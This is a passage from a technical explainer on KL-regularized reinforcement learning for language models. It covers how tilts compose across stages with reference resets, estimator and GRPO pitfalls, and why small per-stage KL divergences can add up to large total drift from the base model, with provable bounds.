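In the running example, A, B and C have probabilities 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259 after two stages at β = 1. Suppose the developer then fine-tunes on examples that are 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, and runs a third reward stage at β = 1. The final probabilities are 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318. Without the supervised stage, C would have ended at 0.598. The accumulated tilt is now 1, measured from the supervised model. A short supervised run would leave some of the earlier tilt in place, but the composition rule doesn't determine how much.

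We can always write the supervised model as a tilt of its predecessor by choosing the implicit reward to fit. This doesn't help us predict the model, because the reward depends on the predecessor and is known only after the stage ends.

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, so an ideal student ends up identical to the teacher. If the teacher is a tilt of the same base model, the student takes on the teacher's accumulated tilt and loses its own. The exception among supervised methods is the weighted training of Shu and colleagues, which follows the rule because its optimum is the exact tilt.

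### Reversing the KL penalty

Suppose the penalty is KL(πref‖π) instead of KL(π‖πref). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

π(y) = β πref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ exceeds the highest reward. The same solution appears in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), which is mainly about penalties toward several references at once.

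With the reversed penalty and β = 1, λ in the running example is about 2.021 and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.445, 0.088 and 0.467. With the ordinary penalty at the same β, the probability of C was only 0.061. The reversed penalty averages over the reference's responses, so greatly increasing the probability of a response that the reference rarely produces has little effect on it.

After a reset, a second reversed stage gives probabilities of 0.171, 0.055 and 0.774, while a single reversed stage from the base model at β = 0.5 gives 0.224, 0.045 and 0.731. No other β makes them match. In a single reversed stage, the ratio πref/π equals (λ − r)/β, which is linear in the reward. Over two stages these ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is quadratic in the reward, and a single stage with the same reward cannot reproduce it when there are three or more distinct reward levels. With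 a pass/fail reward, some β does match, but it differs from prompt to prompt.

The two penalties give nearly the same result when β is large. At β = 10, one stage gives C a probability of 0.0123 with the reversed penalty and 0.0121 with the ordinary one. For a given accumulated tilt, the difference in log-probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/β, so many strongly penalized stages with resets approximately follow the composition rule even with the reversed penalty.

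### When the gradient does not match the penalty

Developers often use a reversed penalty without intending to. They estimate KL(π‖πref) from sampled responses, and two estimates are common:

K1 = log(π/πref),

K3 = log(π/πref) + πref/π − 1.

Both estimates have the right average, but training needs the gradient of the divergence. That gradient has two parts, because changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response comes up. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss and uses automatic differentiation, the software computes only the first part.

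*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that with K1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is exactly zero, so it only adds noise. With K3 in the loss, the average gradient is that of KL(πref‖π). In the paper's small test problems, policies trained with K3 approached the optimum for this reversed divergence as the number of samples grew, while their distance from the intended tilt levelled off. Half the square of K1 has the correct gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence.

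In text generation, each token also affects which tokens can follow. Tang and Munos show that a loss summing a separate penalty for each token ignores this effect and recovers at best part of the gradient. With K3, such a loss does not give even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The reversed formula is therefore exact for single choices, but it only roughly predicts what a language model trained this way will do.

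A simple fix is to subtract β times K1 from the reward without differentiating it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. When each update used fresh samples from the current policy, only K1 in the reward had an unbiased gradient, and it led to better models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. K1 in the loss made training unstable, and K3 in the reward could make it collapse. K3 in the loss trained stably despite its biased gradient, so stable training is not evidence that the composition rule applies.

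*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes another fix, which multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample. Differentiating this ratio supplies the missing part of the gradient. Without the correction, tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference get very large weights, which add noise and degrade later samples. Shah and colleagues note that such a ratio corrects the penalty token by token, and they leave to future work an unbiased version for whole responses sampled from an older policy.

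### GRPO's normalized rewards

K3 in the loss is the standard form of the penalty in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO also changes the reward by sampling a group of responses to each prompt, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average doesn't change the ideal policy, but dividing by the standard deviation does.

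Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses the pass/fail case without clipping and with the correct KL penalty. If the policy that generates the samples succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and the gap between a pass and a fail becomes

1/√(p(1−p)).

The gap is about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5. An ideal stage multiplies the odds of success by exp(gap/β), as if the penalty strength were β√(p(1−p)) instead of β. At β = 1, one stage raises a prompt's success rate from 1% to 99.6%, or from 50% to 88%. With the raw reward, the same prompts would reach 2.7% and 73%.

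These figures assume that the group is large enough to measure p accurately. Mroueh trains with groups of 16 samples. At p = 0.01, 85% of groups that size contain no success and give no signal, and the gap in the others cannot exceed 4.13.

After a reset, the gaps still add up in the exponent. But each gap depends on the success rate at the start of its stage, so the accumulated tilt differs between prompts and can't be calculated from the number of stages alone. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the same effect without stages, with GRPO approximately maximizing arcsin(√p) for each prompt, whereas plain reward maximization would maximize p. The slope of arcsin(√p) is half of the gap above.

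Normalization also makes the target move when the reference is fixed, whereas a raw reward leaves it in place. Mroueh finds that the optimum under GRPO changes with the success rate p, which often settles above its starting value but can also oscillate. At β = 5 and an initial success rate of 0.1%, the formula gives success rates of about 35%, 0.15% and 14% over the first three rounds. If the reference were reset after each round, every round would build on the last, and the same formula would give about 35%, 45% and 55%.

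Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics using GRPO with a fixed reference and β = 0.1, raising its average success rate from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates settled on some prompts and oscillated on others, much as the formula suggests. But at β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e^20, so any problem that the base model solves even occasionally should end near 100%. Training fell far short of that, so the experiment supports the theory's qualitative predictions more than its quantitative ones.

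Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that the policies GRPO would leave unchanged are not exponential tilts when both the normalization and the K3 penalty are in place. With groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, so a margin of 0.001 counts as much as a margin of 10. Correcting the penalty alone restores the exponential form, though the solution may not be unique. Restoring the standard optimum also requires not dividing by the spread of the rewards.

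### Squared losses with a mean-reward baseline

Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 used a different loss, which fits log-probabilities directly to rewards. The exact tilt satisfies β log(π/πref) = r − β log Z for every response, so a developer can sample responses from the reference and minimize the average squared difference between the two sides. Because the log-ratio includes the reference, this loss acts like a KL penalty even though it has no separate KL term.

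When β is small, log Z is hard to estimate from a few samples. The Kimi loss replaces β log Z with the average reward under the reference, which is never larger than β log Z. In the running example at β = 1, the average reward is 0.110 and log Z is 0.198. Matching every target exactly would give probabilities that sum to 1.09, which no policy can do, so the fitted policy can only approximate them.

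Huang and colleagues show that, after removing constants, this loss equals the squared error relative to the exact tilt plus β² KL(πref‖π)². The extra term pulls the policy back toward the reference. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) solve the problem exactly in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. They find that the loss has the same optimum as the usual KL-penalized reward objective with an added χ² penalty, which is the average of (π/πref − 1)² under the reference. This penalty punishes large increases in probability more severely than the KL divergence does, and its weight changes with the rewards the current policy earns.

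For a pass/fail reward at β = 0.5 and an initial success rate of 1%, the two kinds of stage give:

| Completed stages | Exact tilt | Mean-reward baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 35.5% | 24% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 59% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 88% |

With the mean-reward baseline, the multiplier on the odds of success is 6.3 in the first stage, falls to about 4.5 in the third and then rises again, instead of staying at 7.39. Applying the composition rule to such a run would overstate how far the policy has moved.

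The bias has a practical benefit. Xu and colleagues find that the mean-reward version is less sensitive to errors from small samples, which they attribute to the extra penalty. Developers who want the exact target can take the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels log Z. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no bias, and show that a larger β reduces the bias of the mean-reward version.

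### Clipping without a KL penalty

PPO and GRPO usually clip the ratio of the new policy's probability to the sampling policy's. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, raising the ratio above 1.2 doesn't further improve the objective for a response with a better-than-average reward, and lowering it below 0.8 doesn't for a worse-than-average one. Developers who drop the KL penalty often rely on clipping to keep updates small.

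Clipping alone leaves many policies tied for best. In the running example, suppose the base model generates the samples and the developer subtracts the base model's average reward from each reward. Every policy that gives A at most 0.72, B at least 0.108 and C at least 0.012 then achieves the maximum score. For example, probabilities of 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08 score the same as 0, 0.108 and 0.892. Where training ends up depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the network, so a stage that uses only clipping has no tilt to add to the exponent.

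A stage with clipping can still obey the rule if it also has a KL penalty and the clipping range is wide enough. Huang and colleagues show that for rewards between −R and R, the exact tilt is still the optimum when the clipping range runs from exp(−2R/β) to exp(2R/β). In the running example at β = 1, the exact tilt multiplies the probability of C by about 6, so a clipping threshold of 0.2 would interfere.

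The following table assumes that the reference is reset before every stage and that training reaches the optimum wherever there is one.

| Type of stage | Composition rule | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus β KL(π‖πref), one response | Exact | Adds r/β to the exponent |
| Same objective over many steps, unchanged environment | Exact | Combined rewards define one equivalent stage |
| Supervised fine-tuning or distillation | Inapplicable | Restart the count from the new model |
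| Supervised training on reference samples weighted by exp(r/β) | Exact | The optimum is the usual tilt |
| Penalty KL(πref‖π) | Inapplicable | Nearly follows the rule if β is large |
| K1 subtracted from the reward, fresh samples | Exact | The gradient matches the stated penalty |
| K1 differentiated in the loss | Inapplicable | No penalty on average |
| K3 differentiated in the loss | Inapplicable | Reversed penalty for single choices, no simple formula for text |
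| GRPO's normalized reward with a correct KL penalty | Altered | Tilt varies by prompt and stage |
| Squared loss with a mean-reward baseline | Altered | Extra pull toward the reference |
| Squared loss on pairs of responses | Exact | The normalizer cancels |
| Clipping with a KL penalty | Exact if the range is wide enough | A narrow range alters the optimum |
| Clipping alone | Inapplicable | Many policies can tie for the maximum |

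## Why can small KL divergences at each stage add up to a large one overall?

A developer who resets the reference can measure change in two ways. The penalty in stage k limits the per-stage divergence, KL(πk‖πk−1), which compares a policy with the previous checkpoint. Total drift, KL(πn‖π0), compares the final policy with the base model. If the penalty is meant to preserve the base model's existing abilities, total drift is what matters. A monitor that compares the policy with its current reference shows only the per-stage divergence.

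The sum of the per-stage KL divergences does not limit the total drift, because the KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. This is the rule that the direct route between two places is never longer than a detour through a third. Ordinary distances follow it, so adding up the distance covered at each stage does give a limit on the total. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that a true distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, and that the KL divergence does not, even between Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions.

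If the triangle inequality did hold, then

KL(π2‖π0) ≤ KL(π2‖π1) + KL(π1‖π0),

and applying it again for each further stage would show that total drift is at most the sum of the per-stage divergences. A developer who kept three stages below 0.31 each could then promise a total below 0.93. In the running example, with the same reward and β = 1 throughout, the first three stages all stay below 0.31, and total drift reaches 2.486.

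| Completed stages | Per-stage divergence | Sum so far | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.283 | 0.407 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.711 | 2.486 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.858 | 3.673 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.909 | 4.219 |

The gap is already large at the second stage and keeps widening. In the last two rows, the per-stage divergence falls from 0.304 to 0.051 while total drift grows by another 1.7. To anyone watching only the per-stage column, the run would seem to be settling down, even as the model comes to answer C almost every time.

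*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes a method that trains image-reading models in three stages of rising difficulty and resets the reference after each. Its appendix correctly derives that the rewards add up in the exponent, but then credits the reset with "preventing cross-stage KL accumulation" because the divergence from the new reference is zero at the start of each stage. This is a mistake, because the accumulated rewards still drive up divergence from the base model. The reset only returns the penalty to zero, which may well make the next stage easier to optimize.

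*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a failure in which the reward rises steadily, divergence from a frozen reference climbs without limit, and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It warns that refreshing the reference "changes what KL means" and weakens the anchor to the base model. Refreshing also removes a symptom of the failure, because if the developer resets the reference every 100 steps, the measured divergence drops back to zero each time instead of continuing to climb.

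### The missing term

The per-stage values leave something out, and a short derivation shows exactly what. For any response,

log(π2/π0) = log(π2/π1) + log(π1/π0).

Now average both sides over the responses of π2. The left side becomes total drift, KL(π2‖π0), and the first term on the right becomes KL(π2‖π1). The second term does not become KL(π1‖π0), because that divergence averages the same log-ratio over the responses of π1. If stage 1 reached its optimum, the log-ratio is r1/β1 − log Z1, so switching the average from π1 to π2 changes it by the change in r1, divided by β1. Therefore

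KL(π2‖π0) = KL(π2‖π1) + KL(π1‖π0) + (1/β1)( E2[r1] − E1[r1] ),

where E1 and E2 are averages under π1 and π2.

After two stages of the running example, the per-stage divergences are 0.283 and 0.124. The average reward rose by 0.510 during stage 2, from 0.322 to 0.832. Adding this increase to the two per-stage divergences gives the overall divergence in the table, 0.917.

The extra term comes from the first stage's changes to responses that were still uncommon when that stage ended. Stage 1 made response C about six times as likely, a log-ratio of 1.802, but C still made up only 6% of responses, so the change had little weight in the first divergence. Stage 2 raised C to 26%, which gives the same log-ratio more than four times as much weight in the comparison with the base model. Neither per-stage divergence includes this added weight, because the first averages over responses that π1 produces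 and the second measures only the change from π1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves a general version of the identity in which the final distribution can be anything, and only the middle and starting distributions have to be related by a tilt. The identity therefore still holds if stage 2 stops early, uses a different loss or produces an unexpected policy. If stage 1 missed its optimum, β1 log(π1/π0) replaces r1. A developer can estimate the extra term without knowing any reward, by averaging log(π1/π0) over samples from π2 and subtracting its average over samples from π1. If the base model is still available, it is simpler to sample from the latest policy and estimate total drift directly.

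For later stages, the combined reward of all earlier stages replaces r1/β1. Before stage 3 of the running example, that combined reward is 2r. Stage 3 raises the average of r from 0.832 to 1.465, so the extra term is 2 × 0.633 ≈ 1.265. Adding this term and the stage's own divergence of 0.304 takes total drift from 0.917 to 2.486. By stage 3, the extra term, which the monitor misses, is about four times the stage's own divergence, which it shows.

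### Why the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance

A person who walks one metre east and then another metre east is two metres from the start. The squares of the two steps add up to 2, but the squared distance from the start is 4. If the second step goes north instead, the squared distance is 2, and if it goes back west, it is 0. The law of cosines covers all three cases by correcting the sum of the squares with a term that depends on the angle between the steps.

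The KL divergence follows a similar law, with each divergence in the role of half a squared length. Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, uses this law to study investors who distrust their own forecasts, and credits it to Chen and Teboulle (1993). The law's correction term is a kind of inner product between the direction from the middle distribution towards the last and the direction from the middle towards the first. When this term is zero, the two directions form a right angle and the divergences add exactly, as in Pythagoras' theorem.

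For training stages, the question is whether the second stage pushes the policy in the direction of the first. The rewards largely decide this. As a tilt by r2 grows stronger, the average of any other quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with r2, an identity that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states for tilts by a learned proxy reward. When the stages are small, the extra term is therefore approximately

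Cov(r1, r2) / (β1 β2),

with the covariance taken under π1.

If both stages use the same reward, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative. The extra term is also never negative for larger ideal stages, because each stage either raises the average reward or leaves it unchanged. Total drift is then at least the sum of the per-stage divergences, so adding them up gives only a lower bound.

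The extra term is near zero when the stages reward unrelated things. Suppose half of the base model's responses are polite and half are short, with politeness and length independent. Stage 1 gives polite responses a reward of 1, stage 2 gives short responses a reward of 1, and β = 1. Each stage has a KL divergence of 0.111 from its own reference. Rewarding shortness does not change how many responses are polite, so the extra term is exactly zero and the total drift from the base model is 0.222. If both stages had rewarded politeness, the total would have been 0.328.

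When stage 2 works against stage 1, the extra term is negative. An earlier variant of the running example followed the original reward with a stage at β = 0.5 that rewarded only A. The two stages' divergences are 0.124 and 0.165, but the average of the original reward falls by 0.266 in the second stage, so total drift is only 0.023, less than either stage's divergence. In the extreme case, a second stage with reward −r1 at the same β restores the base model exactly, and total drift is zero.

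We would have to measure a real sequence of stages to know which of these cases applies to it. Training first for helpful conversation and then for mathematics may be close to the unrelated case. Periodically retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons is probably closer to the repeated case, because successive reward models are supposed to agree about most responses.

### How drift grows when the reward repeats

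With a single reward r, the policy depends only on the accumulated tilt s, so total drift does too. Let m(s) be the average reward at tilt s and Z(s) the normalizer of a single tilt from the base model. By the formula for a single stage,

KL(πs‖π0) = s m(s) − log Z(s).

The derivative of log Z(s) is m(s), and m(s), as before, rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. By the product rule, the derivative of the first term is m(s) + s Var(r), and subtracting m(s) leaves

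d/ds KL(πs‖π0) = s · Var(r).

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) both prove this formula, using β for the tilt instead of s. Both conclude that drift from the base model never falls as the tilt grows, because neither factor can be negative.

The divergence from the original model grows at a rate of s times the variance, where s is the total tilt so far. At the start, s is near zero and a little extra tilt hardly changes the divergence. Later, the same extra tilt adds more, in proportion to the tilt already accumulated. A reset restarts the count, so the divergence from the latest reference grows at a rate equal to the tilt since that reset times the variance. In the third stage of the running example, s moves from 2 to 3. During that stage, the weight on the variance rises from 2 to 3 for the total drift,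 but only from 0 to 1 for the per-stage divergence. *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about reusing each batch of samples several times, expresses the divergence in both directions as integrals of the variance, and the same comparison can be read from those.

If the variance stays close to some value v, adding up the rate gives a total drift of about v s²/2. One stage at penalty strength β has s = 1/β, so its divergence is about v/(2β²). After n such stages s = n/β, and

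total drift ≈ n² · v/(2β²).

Together, n small equal stages produce about n² times the divergence of one stage, so adding up the per-stage divergences underestimates the overall divergence by a factor of about n.

The Gaussian case follows this law exactly. Suppose each outcome y is a real number, the base model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is y itself. Each stage multiplies the current density by exp(y/β) and renormalizes, which raises the mean by 1/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. With β = 5, each stage moves the mean by 0.2, so the per-stage divergence is 0.02. Ten stages move the mean by 2, so the divergence from the base model is 2.0, although the per-stage divergences add up to only 0.2. After a hundred stages, the divergence from the base model would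 be 200, while the per-stage divergences would add up to 2.

The total drift also depends on the direction of each stage. If each of the ten stages rewarded a different, independent coordinate of a ten-dimensional Gaussian, the shifts would be at right angles and the total drift would be 0.2. In *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that two small divergences ε1 and ε2 combine to give at most about (√ε1 + √ε2)², so small steps that all push the same way come close to the largest total drift possible for Gaussians.

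In the running example, the n² law is only a rough guide because the variance changes. The variance is 0.118 under the base model, 0.340 after one stage at β = 1 and 0.657 after two. Total drift is therefore 7.4 times that of the first stage after two stages and 20 times after three, whereas the law gives 4 and 9. Smaller stages fit the law better at the start. For ten stages, the law gives 100 times the divergence of one. The actual figure is 107 times at β = 100 and 196 times at β = 10, where ten stages reach as far as a single stage at β = 1. When good responses are initially rare, the variance tends to rise as they become more common, and the n² law then underestimates early drift.

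### Making each stage smaller does not help

Cautious developers might respond by raising β, so that each stage changes the policy less, and running more stages. This lowers the divergence at each stage and even the sum of these divergences, but total drift is the same if the stages end at the same accumulated tilt.

A small stage raises the average reward by about v/β and has a divergence of about v/(2β²), which is the gain in reward divided by 2β. Adding up over all stages,

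sum of per-stage divergences ≈ (total gain in average reward) / (2β).

In the running example, the policy that answers C 94% of the time has an average reward 1.825 above the base model's. The per-stage divergences should then sum to about 0.91 for five stages at β = 1 (the exact value is 0.909), 0.091 for fifty at β = 10 and 0.0091 for five hundred at β = 100. In all three cases the final policy is the same and total drift is 4.219. With five hundred stages, the average per-stage divergence is about 0.00002, which would look negligible on any monitor.

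*Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) obtains the same scaling in statistics, for methods that move samples from an easy distribution to a difficult one through intermediate distributions. The sum of the stepwise divergences along a fixed path divided into T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In that setting the scaling is useful, because each step becomes easy and the path ends at the distribution the statistician wants to sample from.

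The same is true of reference resets when the aim is to maximize a trustworthy reward. Huang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty with frequent resets because each stage then stays in a small KL neighbourhood of its reference, where optimization is easy, and the successive neighbourhoods still lead to the best policy. Any policy that nearly always answers C has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from the base model, but the per-stage divergences can add up to less than that because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Moving far from the base model in small steps is welcome if the developer trusts the reward, but not if they were relying on the penalty to limit the damage the reward can do.

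### Where the growth stops

With finitely many possible responses, total drift under one repeated reward cannot grow forever. In the limit, only the highest-reward responses S remain, each with 1/π0(S) times its original probability. The log-ratio is therefore the same for all of them, and

total drift → −log π0(S).

Total drift never decreases from one stage to the next, so it cannot exceed this limit. In the running example, S contains only C, which has a base probability of 0.01, so the limit is log 100 ≈ 4.605. After five stages, total drift reaches 92% of this limit. Under the n² law, ten stages would produce a hundred times the divergence of the first, which is impossible because the limit is only 37 times that value.

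How tightly the ceiling limits drift depends on the reward. With a pass/fail check, S contains every correct response, so if the base model already solves a prompt half the time, the KL divergence from the base model on that prompt can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69. A reward model that gives nearly every text a slightly different score may leave a single response in S. If that response is 200 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of one half, the ceiling is about 139, which is so high that it hardly limits drift at all.

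Prompts approach their ceilings at different times, just as their success rates rose at different times in the pass/fail example at β = 0.5. After four stages in that example, the prompt that began at 50% has a total drift of 0.69 and is almost at its ceiling. The prompt that began at one in a million has a drift of only 0.02, so a developer who checked it then would find it practically unchanged. Three stages later, its drift is 6.9, about half of its ceiling of 13.8.

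### Why no formula in the per-stage values can limit the total

So far, total drift has exceeded the sum of the per-stage divergences by moderate factors, except when there were many stages. For arbitrary rewards, however, no function of the per-stage divergences bounds the total, even with only two stages. This rules out even a loose bound such as ten times the sum.

Consider an event that the base model produces with probability e^−100, or about 4 in 10^44. Stage 1 raises its probability to 0.01 and stage 2 to 0.1. Neither stage alters the relative probabilities of responses within the event, or of those outside it. The divergence then depends only on the event's new probability q and old probability p:

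q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The KL divergence for stage 1 is 0.944, because the event has a log-ratio of about 95 but only 1% of responses contain it. For stage 2 it is 0.144, because the event's probability rises only from 1% to 10%. Measured from the base model, however, 10% of responses now have a log-ratio of about 98, so the total divergence is 9.67, compared with 1.09 for the sum of the two stages.

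The formula gives an exact value here and a minimum in general, because sorting responses into two groups discards information, which can lower a divergence but never raise it. So once the event's probability has gone from e^−100 to 0.1, the total is at least 9.67, however the other responses are rearranged. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same property of divergences to work out how far a model has to move before it can reliably solve problems that it rarely solved before. The formula also gives a rough check when only behaviour counts are available. In the running example, C's rise from 1% to 94% implies a total drift of at least 4.10, close to the true 4.22.

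Making the event rarer widens the gap as far as one likes:

| Event under π0 | Under π1 | Under π2 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^−100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.944 | 0.144 | 9.67 |
| e^−10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.999 | 0.142 | 300 |
| e^−1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.016 | 1.000 | 0.139 | 16,000 |

The stage 1 divergence never exceeds 1 and the stage 2 divergence never exceeds 0.15, yet the total divergence has no limit. To extend the table, suppose the event has probability e^−L under the base model. Stage 1 raises this to about 1/L, which keeps its divergence near 1. Stage 2 raises it to a small constant divided by log L, which keeps the second divergence near that constant. The total divergence is then roughly the constant times L/log L, which grows without bound. Replacing the 1 in 1/L with a smaller constant shrinks the first divergence too, so the total can grow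 without bound however tightly a developer limits the two stages.

These cases require an extreme reward. Raising the odds of the event that far in stage 1 takes a reward gap between responses inside and outside the event of 95.4β in the first row and nearly a million times β in the third. Stage 2 of the first row requires a gap of only 2.4 times its own β, so if both stages used the same reward, β would have to be about 40 times as large in stage 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 10β when β = 0.1. When β = 0.01, it can reach 100β, which is just enough for the first row.

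In practice, a developer would need around 10^43 samples from the base model to see an event of probability e^−100 even once. Training could not find such an event by sampling, though training on other responses might raise its probability indirectly. The counterexample therefore shows the limits of what the two numbers can guarantee, but it doesn't predict what a typical run will do. To get a guarantee, a developer needs more information, such as the range of the rewards relative to β.

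## Which limits on the total change from the base model can be proved?

Per-stage KL divergences alone put no limit on total drift, because each one is an average and can stay small even when the probability of a rare response changes enormously. To prove a limit, a developer needs either another fact about the stages, such as the range of the rewards, or a different measure of change. Below, the running example uses the same reward and β = 1 in every stage, which gives a total drift of 0.917 after two stages and 2.486 after three.

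### The largest log-ratio

Instead of averaging log(P/Q), we can take its largest value over all responses:

D∞(P‖Q) = max log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

This is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, one of a family of measures that van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, survey in detail. Unlike the KL divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality. For any response, log(πn/π0) is the sum of the log-ratios of the n stages, and each of these is at most the largest log-ratio of its stage. Since an average cannot exceed a maximum, it follows that

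KL(πn‖π0) ≤ D∞(πn‖π0) ≤ D∞(π1‖π0) + ... + D∞(πn‖πn−1).

The proof needs no assumptions about the rewards or the training. In the running example, the three stages have largest log-ratios of 1.802, 1.451 and 0.839. Their sum, 4.092, equals the largest log-ratio between π3 and π0 because response C gains most in every stage. Total drift is lower, at 2.486, because it averages over A and B as well as C.

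When stages reward different responses, the sum of their largest log-ratios can be far above the largest log-ratio between the final model and the base model. In the earlier variant where a second stage at β = 0.5 rewarded only A, the sum is 2.06, but no response ends up with a log-ratio above 0.06.

The largest log-ratio also accounts for the event with base probability e^−100 in the earlier counterexample. The largest log-ratios of the two stages are 95.4 and 2.3, which add up to a valid limit of 97.7, though this is well above the true drift of 9.67.

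A developer cannot measure D∞ by sampling, because the response with the largest log-ratio may never appear in the sample. If a stage reaches its optimum, however, we can bound D∞ using R, the range of the rewards. The log-ratio is r/β − log Z, and log Z is at least the lowest reward divided by β, so the log-ratio is at most R/β. When every stage uses the same reward, total drift is at most sR, which is 6 after three stages of the running example.

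### Rewards with a limited range

A better limit for small tilts comes from differential privacy, the study of how much a published result reveals about any one person. The exponential mechanism, a standard tool in that field, works much like a tilt, picking an option with probability proportional to the exponential of a score. In *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, Rogers and Steinke (2021) prove that if the log-ratio between two distributions stays within an interval of length η, their KL divergence is at most η²/8.

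The proof uses Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any random quantity X that stays within an interval of length η:

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp( λE[X] + λ²η²/8 ).

Let X be log(πn/π0) for a response drawn from πn, and set λ = −1. The average of X is then the total drift, KL(πn‖π0). The left-hand side is the average of π0/πn under πn, which equals 1 because it is the sum of the base model's probabilities. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ exp(−KL(πn‖π0) + η²/8), so total drift is at most η²/8.

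If every stage reaches its optimum, log(πn/π0) is the combined reward minus a constant. With one repeated reward, its range is sR, and therefore

KL(πn‖π0) ≤ s²R²/8.

If the stages use different rewards, the sum of Rk/βk replaces sR. After three stages of the running example, s = 3 and R = 2, so the limit is (3 × 2)²/8 = 4.5.

The growth formula for total drift shows why this bound is loose. Drift grows at a rate of s times the variance of the reward, and the variance of a quantity with range R is at most R²/4. Substituting this maximum and integrating from 0 to s gives s²R²/8 again. In the running example, the maximum variance is 1, but the actual variance starts at 0.118 and reaches only 0.657 after two stages.

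Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, replace η²/8 with the best limit that the range alone can give:

η/(e^η − 1) + log( (e^η − 1)/η ) − 1.

At η = 6 this limit is 3.22. A pass/fail reward can reach it. If the base model succeeds about 1.2% of the time and the accumulated tilt is 6, the success rate rises to about 84% and the total drift is 3.22. For large η the limit is close to η − log η − 1, so it eventually grows in proportion to the number of stages rather than the square of that number.

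All these limits are very loose when the penalty is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.01, a single stage has η = 100, and even the tightest limit allows a drift of 94.4. But for a pass/fail reward on a prompt that the base model solves half the time, drift cannot exceed the 0.69 derived earlier. The limits here are higher because they are based on the range of the reward and don't account for how often the base model succeeds.

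### Using the per-stage KL divergence as well

Total drift after two stages equals the sum of the per-stage divergences plus (E2[r1] − E1[r1])/β1, the extra term in the three-term identity. If stage 2 stays close to π1 and r1 rarely takes extreme values, stage 2 can raise the average of r1 by only a limited amount, which limits how large the extra term can be.

The standard way to express the second condition is to say that r1 is σ-sub-Gaussian under π1, meaning that for every λ,

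E1[ exp( λ(r1 − E1[r1]) ) ] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

Roughly, the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. By Hoeffding's lemma, any reward with range R satisfies this with σ = R/2.

To limit the extra term, consider a hypothetical stage with reference π1, reward λr1 and penalty strength 1, where λ is positive. The best possible score in that stage is the logarithm of its normalizer, and π2 cannot beat it:

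λE2[r1] − KL(π2‖π1) ≤ log E1[exp(λr1)] ≤ λE1[r1] + λ²σ²/2.

Rearranging gives

E2[r1] − E1[r1] ≤ KL(π2‖π1)/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2KL(π2‖π1))/σ. Substituting that value into the three-term identity gives

KL(π2‖π0) ≤ KL(π2‖π1) + KL(π1‖π0) + (σ/β1) √(2KL(π2‖π1)).

This bound requires stage 1 to have reached its optimum, but π2 can be any policy. In the running example, σ = 1 and the second stage's divergence is 0.283, so the extra term is at most 0.752. Its actual value is 0.510. Adding the two per-stage divergences to 0.752 gives a limit of 1.16 on total drift. The actual drift is 0.917.

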